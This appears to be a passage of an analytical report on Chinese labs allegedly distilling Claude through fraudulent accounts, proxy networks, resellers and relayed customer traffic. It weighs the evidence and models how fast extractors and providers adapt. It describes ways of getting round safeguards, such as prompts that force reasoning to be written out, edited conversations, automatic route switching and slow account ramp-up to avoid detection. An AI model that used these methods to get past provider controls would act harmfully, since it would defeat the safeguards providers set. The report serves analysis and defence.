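DeepSeek asked Claude for politically acceptable alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. DeepSeek also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind them. Hiding the reasoning trace doesn't prevent this, because Claude writes a new explanation in its visible reply. The explanation may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but it can still be good training material.

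Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies told it they had seen the same actors on their platforms. It found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

Anthropic doesn't say which of the three companies used the proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts, or how many of those accounts were used for extraction. The network also served unrelated customers, so we can't assume its accounts make up most of the 24,000.

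Metadata of this kind is reasonable evidence of who used an account, but it can't show how much the company's models improved. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", although Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. He also said the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. Anthropic's announcement includes none of the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attributions and counts on trust.

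### What the September report added

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it knew of. In September, Anthropic named seven companies and gave counts for five of them. These counts were much larger than the February figures, and the table compares the two.

| Company | February report | September report | Fraudulent accounts in the September report |
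|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days | no figure |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days | 273 during one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days | over 1,500 |
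| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | no figure |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure | no figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the rise could come from better detection, and the two reports cover different periods and companies. But Alibaba's exchanges alone would have cost $8.3 million at the worked example's prices, so the earlier estimate of about a million dollars for a large campaign looks low. At the usual reseller price, Alibaba would have paid about $1.2 million.

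According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. They then turned the results into fine-tuning data for Alibaba's Qwen models. The requests focused on software engineering, long agent tasks, and kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. Alibaba also used Claude to build practice environments for reinforcement learning and to research model designs. These uses could have helped Alibaba too, but the test scores of a model trained on Claude's replies wouldn't capture that help.

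The companies used their accounts differently. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. The average account in the February disclosure sent fewer than that in total. A limit of 200 exchanges a day per account would have forced Alibaba to use about 15,000 accounts at the peak. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Any limit low enough to affect Moonshot would have been too strict for honest customers.

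Heavy use also lowers the extractor's cost per exchange of passing identity checks. If an extractor paid $30 for an identity and the resulting account lasted ten days at Alibaba's peak rate, the identity would add about a third of a cent to the cost of each exchange.

Requests should be attributed to particular companies with caution. Alibaba mainly used two pools of fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic found that some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The account alone doesn't identify the sender, so dividing that traffic between companies requires evidence about each request. The September report describes what each company did in much more detail than how Anthropic identified those companies.

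### Serving Claude to another company's customers

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes sent their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them. DeepSeek selected requests that came from coding tools such as Claude Code. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to extract Claude's reasoning for training, and DeepSeek built a similar system.

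This arrangement gives an extractor free prompts, written by customers working on real problems. Customers' payments also offset the cost of the queries. However, a request that Moonshot relayed just to answer a customer isn't necessarily training data. DeepSeek's total rose about 80-fold between the two reports, but we can't conclude that it trained on 80 times as much data without knowing how many of these exchanges it kept.

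Xiaomi instead answered its customers with its own MiMo models, then later replayed the saved conversations to Claude to generate training data. It launched one model with a free trial, and most of the extraction began as the trial was ending, so Anthropic suspects that the trial was meant to attract the necessary traffic. The timing fits that explanation, but companies offer free trials for many reasons.

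Customers whose requests ended up at Claude had no way to consent. Their requests included live passwords for a Russian government database, a Chinese technology company's internal plans, and camera footage that a person Anthropic considers likely affiliated with the Chinese military was using to track someone. Xiaomi's traffic contained personal and company data from hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages. Many had reached Xiaomi through routers that Americans and Europeans commonly use, although Anthropic found no sign that data from people in the US was exposed. Anthropic's description of this material also shows how much a provider can read when it investigates extraction.

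### Why bought transcripts escape controls on the buyer

Anthropic says SenseTime bought some of its Claude conversations from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that recorded their users' exchanges. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the service's purpose is to collect training data. That is a reasonable guess, but a business that only wanted to make money from restricted access might offer the same models.

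A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account with the provider, so it can avoid identity checks, quotas and bans. It can add to its training set without querying the model itself.

Detection also fails, because the prompts come from ordinary customers who aren't writing them for extraction. One customer is repairing a website and another is translating a contract, so the provider doesn't see thousands of variations on a template or a concentration on one skill. A reseller with 10,000 customers who each sent 50 requests a day would record 15 million exchanges a month, more than MiniMax's entire campaign in the February report.

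The provider can still ban the reseller's accounts, which stops the supply of new transcripts, but the buyer keeps the old ones and can look for another vendor. Hidden reasoning is a better defence here, because a transcript contains only what the customer received, and on Claude's newest models another account can't use the encrypted reasoning. The customers also had no reason to ask Claude to reveal its reasoning, so a buyer gets less of it than an extractor that writes its own prompts.

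Buyers of transcripts also can't ask for a better reply to a hard problem, request thousands of examples of a missing skill or use the teacher model to grade the student model. If the reseller substituted a cheaper model, the transcripts contain that model's replies under Claude's name. Transcripts have no public price, but a seller could offer them for much less than new queries cost because the reseller's customers have already paid for the replies.

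### The joint advisory and its chronology

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known outside China as Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe the same routes as Anthropic, including transfer stations, cloud companies and routers, along with software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They say companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, so they advise providers to watch for accounts with far more usage than expected for their subscription price.

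The advisory's account of DeepSeek can't be right as written. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used twelve American models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, according to VentureBeat, R1 in January 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month later, after the period the advisory gives and too late to help train the original versions of R1 and V3. Of the twelve models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" existed when R1 came out.

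The advisory can be read more charitably on V3, because DeepSeek kept using that name for updated versions until late 2025. DeepSeek also updated R1, but in May 2025, before GPT-5. The agencies may have combined a list of models that DeepSeek queried over a longer period with the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models. If so, DeepSeek could have queried the listed models even though the advisory is wrong about what it trained.

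The error matters because the advisory uses R1 and V3 to challenge DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency. It calls the company's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because that figure leaves out the true cost of extracted data. Only models available in 2024 could have contributed to that training run. The queries would also add little to the total, since the earlier estimate of $160,000 for a dataset of R1's size is about 3% of $5.6 million. The agencies would have a stronger case if by "true cost" they meant what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself, but they would then need to show how much of its data came from American models.

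The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights, so Moonshot didn't need to bypass any access controls to use it. The advisory also says that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report says that Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models. It mentions one distillation case that involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the attempt on Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. The two accounts may cover different evidence, but Anthropic's doesn't confirm the agencies' claim.

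The advisory's broadest claim is that distillation forms the core of these companies' AI development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, though volume is poor evidence of how much a model learned. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges make it harder to believe that extraction is a minor experiment, but we can't determine from that count what Qwen would have scored without them.

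### What the accused say, and what others can confirm

The accused companies have not publicly answered many of the specific allegations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published its story in February. Alibaba didn't immediately respond in September, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Singaporean news report. Failing to reply before publication doesn't amount to admitting the allegations. Moonshot did claim that architecture, not distillation, improved Kimi K3, but that doesn't address whether the company used fraudulent accounts or relayed customers' requests.

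In July, Chinese regulators defended distillation to American officials as a standard technique but did not say whether false accounts are acceptable. Qian's reporting suggests that Beijing tolerates resale without necessarily directing it. Transfer stations break Chinese rules on registering AI services, yet most small ones go unpunished. She also sees little official desire to stop Chinese developers from using American models.

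Anthropic has commercial and political interests in these accusations. In February it argued that Chinese progress depends significantly on extraction and therefore doesn't show that export controls on chips have failed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more cautious in January 2025. According to VentureBeat, he took no position then on reports of distillation and accepted DeepSeek's account of how it trained its model.

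Independent evidence is strongest for the resale market. Journalists have described the sellers, Qian and Lenhard have recorded their prices, and academic researchers have bought access and tested it. Zhang and colleagues also found that 11 of the 17 resellers they identified ran on the open-source One-API software or programs derived from it, which fits Qian's description of resellers as easy to replace.

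The evidence partly supports the claim that Chinese companies extract from American models. Just Security notes that OpenAI and Google reported similar activity in the same month as Anthropic. OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot overlap with Anthropic's, but OpenAI has a similar commercial interest. Google's report describes attempts to extract from Gemini but doesn't attribute the 100,000-prompt campaign to a Chinese company. The joint advisory names five of the seven companies Anthropic named, though it would add little independent confirmation if the agencies relied on the providers' records.

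We have only Anthropic's word for the exact volumes, SenseTime's purchase of transcripts and MiniMax's shell company. Outsiders could test one of its more surprising claims by checking whether Kimi's or DeepSeek's replies come from Claude, with the same methods researchers used to identify substitute models at resellers. They would need to send requests through coding tools as well as ordinary chat, because DeepSeek reportedly relayed only selected traffic. A negative result now wouldn't prove that the companies never relayed requests to Claude, but regular tests would make it harder for them to do so unnoticed in the future.

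## How fast do extractors adapt, and how fast do providers respond?

At least one extractor has redirected its traffic within a day, but nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how long extractors take to get past a new control. Adaptation time is the time between a control taking effect and extraction returning to a stated share of its earlier level. If V₀ is the daily volume before the control and V(t) is the volume t days after it, the adaptation time for a share s is the first day after the initial fall on which

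V(t) ≥ s × V₀

The share of the original volume has to be stated because extraction may recover gradually. For example, a new check might cut an extractor's requests from 100,000 a day to 10,000. If the volume then passes 50,000 on day 5 and 90,000 on day 19, the adaptation time is 5 days for a share of 50% and 19 days for 90%.

### What a measurement needs

To measure adaptation time, we need a control with a known starting date, the volume of extraction before and after that date, and the traffic on other paths. Without data on other paths, we can't tell whether extractors have stopped or switched paths. If extraction through a provider's own API falls from 100,000 requests a day to 20,000 while extraction through a cloud company rises from zero to 70,000, the provider's figures show a fall of 80%, but total extraction has fallen by only 10%.

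No public source appears to supply all three. Anthropic's account of its restrictions on Claude's reasoning comes closest. Its help page gives the date of the check on edited conversations, and its October post estimates that harvested data fell by 90 to 99%. But Anthropic hasn't published daily volumes, which would show whether extraction had begun to recover, and it can't see what distillers collect from other companies.

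Extractors may also be able to switch to weaker Anthropic models. KultureGeek reports that when Anthropic announced its results in October, the two-stage classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Weaker models didn't necessarily have the same protection, and an extractor that moved to one of them could keep collecting data, though of lower quality.

Anthropic at first exempted older accounts from the check on edited conversations on several models. If extraction from those accounts rose in September, Anthropic could tell from the date of the rise how quickly extractors noticed the exemption and acted on it. Anthropic later extended the check to all accounts, but it describes this as part of a phased introduction, so we can't infer that extractors had already moved to older accounts.

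### How quickly extractors have moved

The table lists cases in which an extractor, or someone collecting outputs for training, responded to a change.

| Trigger | Response | Interval | Who measured it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new Claude model came out during MiniMax's campaign | MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model | Within 24 hours | Anthropic | Speed when nothing is in the way |
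| Anthropic bans an account | The proxy network replaces it | Not given | Anthropic | Replacement is routine |
| A provider blocks one route | Software switches to another automatically | Not given | NSA, CISA and FBI | Extractors prepare for blocks in advance |
| OpenAI blocked API users in China in July 2024 | Shanghai researchers published work using about 5,000 o1 answers | Under five months | Calculated from public dates | The block didn't keep new outputs out |
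| Anthropic exposed Moonshot on 23 February 2026 | Moonshot made over 23 million exchanges from May to July | At most 158 days | Calculated from Anthropic's reports | Extraction returned at a larger scale |
| Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Moonshot previewed Kimi K3 on 16 July | At most 37 days | Calculated from public dates | Little about adaptation, because K3's use of Fable is disputed |

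The best-known figure is the 24 hours MiniMax took to redirect traffic to a new model, but this measures how fast an extractor responds to an opportunity. Nothing blocked MiniMax from using the new model, and it may have had to change little more than the model's name in its requests. To get past a control, an extractor must also notice it and find a way around it, and either step could take much longer than redirecting traffic.

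How quickly an extractor notices a countermeasure depends on what the provider tells it. Anthropic's check on edited conversations returns an error, which the extractor sees at once. It could take longer to notice that the API has silently dropped another account's reasoning, and altered replies may be harder still to recognise. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that extractors use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures, but they don't say how long this takes.

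If an extractor keeps spare accounts or a second reseller ready, its software could switch within seconds of a ban. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed, which would make careless replacements easy to spot. An extractor could respond by increasing each account's use slowly, but it would then get fewer exchanges from each account. If an account took seven days to build up steadily to full use and lasted ten days in total, it would yield 6.5 days' worth of exchanges at full use instead of 10, and the account cost of each exchange would rise by 54%.

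Moonshot's return is the closest we have to an adaptation time. Its count for May to July was nearly seven times the one Anthropic reported in February. Moonshot may have recovered long before the end of July, so 158 days is only an upper limit. Anthropic doesn't say when it banned the earlier accounts or how long the earlier campaign lasted, so we can't compare daily volumes.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5 in a few weeks?

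The US government's account of Kimi K3 implies very fast extraction. In *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, Chow (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, had accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation. In a post quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform that let it "quickly switch between multiple methods of access to avoid detection", but he didn't say how quickly.

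Extractors had more than 15 but fewer than 37 days in which they could have distilled Fable before the Kimi K3 preview. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, its technical and safety report, on 9 June, 37 days before the preview. Access was then suspended for part of that period, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July after the Commerce Department's restrictions. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) treats 1 July as the release date, so its count of 15 days leaves out the part of June when Fable was available. It reports doubts that 15 days was long enough for large-scale distillation.

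Moonshot could have collected the data in 15 days. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek made over 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in 14 days, about twelve times Lambert's estimate for a whole fine-tuning set. Training would have been harder to fit in, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Moonshot is very unlikely to have trained a model that large from scratch in two weeks. If Moonshot used Fable's outputs, it probably added them during the last stages of training.

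ChrisGPT, a pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV, claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally by April or May. If so, that would rule out Fable as the source of K3's basic abilities, but not as a source of late improvements, because Moonshot could have continued to fine-tune the model afterwards.

K3 also sometimes calls itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, in which K3 did so in a significant share of its replies. This is some evidence that K3 learned from Claude's text, but that text could have come from public data, and the name doesn't show which Claude model wrote it or when. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models, which is another reason for doubt.

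### How fast providers respond

Providers can ban accounts much faster than they can change how their products work. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes less than two hours after an operation began.

| Trigger | Provider's response | Interval | Who measured it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extraction operation begins | Anthropic bans accounts | Sometimes under two hours | Anthropic, reported by KultureGeek | Some operations are quick to recognise |
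| MiniMax collects training data | Anthropic detects the campaign before MiniMax releases its model | Not given | Anthropic | Detection can come before the copied model does |
| Anthropic publishes its accusations on 23 February 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic start exchanging data on copying attempts in April | 5 to 9 weeks | Calculated from public dates | Coordination takes longer than a ban |
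| A campaign against OpenAI's hidden reasoning is active by the first week of July | OpenAI discloses it in September | 8 to 13 weeks | Calculated from OpenAI's dates | Time to disclosure; OpenAI may have acted sooner |
| Anthropic reports Moonshot's attempts to extract reasoning on 23 February | Anthropic starts checking for edited conversations on 31 August | 27 weeks | Calculated from Anthropic's dates | A change to the API can take months |
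| Testers find a way past Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic fixes it | Not given | Anthropic, reported by KultureGeek | Repairs happen, at an unknown speed |

Two hours is long enough to collect a useful amount of data. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which is almost 250,000 in two hours. Someone who wanted 10,000 examples of one skill would have them in about five minutes at that rate. For a larger campaign, the effect of fast bans depends on how long the extractor takes to start again. If the provider stops an operation after d hours and the extractor needs r hours to resume, the extractor is collecting for this share of the time:

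d/(d + r)

If a provider bans an extractor after every two hours of collection and the extractor takes one hour to resume, it still spends 67% of its time collecting. To cut collection by 90% compared with no bans, the provider would have to make each restart take 18 hours, and to cut it by 99%, more than eight days. The proxy network that ran 20,000 accounts at once would presumably have depended far less on quick restarts, unless Anthropic banned most of its accounts together.

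The 27 weeks before Anthropic checked for edited conversations aren't a reliable measure of how quickly it responded. Anthropic doesn't say that Moonshot used edited conversations, and by February Anthropic already had tools to detect prompts that asked for Claude's reasoning. Its help page calls editing earlier turns a "publicly documented" technique, but doesn't give the date it was first published.

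A provider has good reason to make such changes slowly. Anthropic has to avoid breaking thousands of products that edit conversations for ordinary reasons, while extractors only have to keep their own software working. Small repairs to the classifier should be quicker. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has already blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to reproduce it between tags. An extractor can respond by rewording the request, which probably takes less time than finding another flaw in the API.

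### What delay is worth

A control that lasts only a short time still helps if the extractor is in a hurry. Epoch AI puts the median time that a leading model stays ahead at seven weeks. If an extractor collects data at a steady rate over those seven weeks, a control that stops it completely for one day removes about 2% of the data it would have collected, and one that stops it for two weeks removes about 29%.

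The extractor can reduce the loss by collecting faster once it gets past the control. If it works at m times its earlier rate for the remaining days, the share it loses is

1 − m × (49 − t)/49

A result below zero means that it has made up everything and could stop early.

| Time the control holds | Loss at the old rate | Loss if collection is then 20% faster | Loss if collection is then 40% faster |
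|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 7 days | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 29% | 14% | 0 |
| 28 days | 57% | 49% | 40% |

Large extractors may have the capacity to catch up. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges covered all 92 days from May to July, it averaged about 1.6 million a day and peaked at around 1.8 times that. Catching up wouldn't increase the query bill, because the total number of exchanges stays the same, but it would mainly require more accounts at once. In the earlier MiniMax example, with a limit of 200 exchanges a day per account, a 40% higher rate would take about 430 extra accounts. At $50 each, they would cost about $22,000, or 3% of the query bill.

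Repeated delays are harder to make up. Suppose a provider introduces a new control every four weeks and the extractor needs a week to get past each one. The extractor can collect data in only three weeks out of four, so it would have to work a third faster in those weeks to collect as much as it would have without the controls. Each workaround also takes engineering time, and the provider gets another chance to detect the extractor each time it returns.

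Comparing a delay with the seven-week window probably overstates the delay's value, because developers can still train a weaker model on the outputs of one that no longer ranks first. For a company trying to catch up, the size of its lag may be a more relevant comparison. NDTV cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. A two-week delay would add roughly a tenth to that gap, and only if the developer couldn't use the time to work on something else.

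### Why the evidence may mislead

Providers can measure their response times only for campaigns they detect, which makes them look faster than they are. Suppose a provider faces ten extraction campaigns. It stops four after two hours and two after 60 days, and never notices the other four. The median response time among the campaigns it knows about is two hours. If we include the ones it missed, the median is 60 days.

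The campaigns that were stopped quickly also matter least, because they collected the least data. If every campaign in this example collected 200,000 exchanges a day, the four that lasted two hours would have collected about 67,000 in total, compared with 24 million for the two that lasted 60 days. The provider could truthfully say that it stopped two-thirds of known campaigns within two hours, even though those campaigns collected only 0.3% of the exchanges it knew had been taken.

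How a provider counts restarts can distort the figures further. If an extractor returns with new accounts after every ban, the provider might record each return as a separate operation. A month-long effort that was banned every two hours and resumed immediately each time would then appear as 360 operations, each stopped within two hours.

Evidence about extractors has a different bias. A company that moves half its traffic overnight leaves more to describe in a public report than one that meets a new check and gives up, so published cases probably make extractors look faster than they usually are. Providers also have reasons to emphasise different things at different times. In February 2026, when Anthropic wanted other companies and governments to act, it described campaigns "growing in intensity and sophistication". In October, when it was announcing its own defences, it emphasised how much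 they had reduced extraction. Both accounts can be true, since the defences changed in between.

Detected extraction can fall for at least three reasons. Extractors may have given up because extraction takes too much money or effort (deterrence), moved to another provider or a weaker model (displacement), or learned to look more like ordinary customers (better hiding). The provider's own count can be the same in all three cases, but other evidence could help distinguish them.

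If a control displaces extractors, extraction should rise somewhere else soon after the control takes effect. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could look for such a rise because, according to The Insider, they have exchanged data on copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum since April 2026. They would still miss extractors that moved to a developer outside the exchange or bought transcripts from a reseller.

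It is harder to detect when extractors get better at hiding, because the provider would need a detection method that didn't rely on the signals they had learned to avoid. Each month, it could investigate a random sample of the accounts its classifiers had cleared. If the share of extractors in that sample rose while the number of detected cases fell, better hiding would explain some of the apparent improvement. The sample would have to be large, because extraction is rare among ordinary accounts, and reviewers would see more conversations from honest customers.
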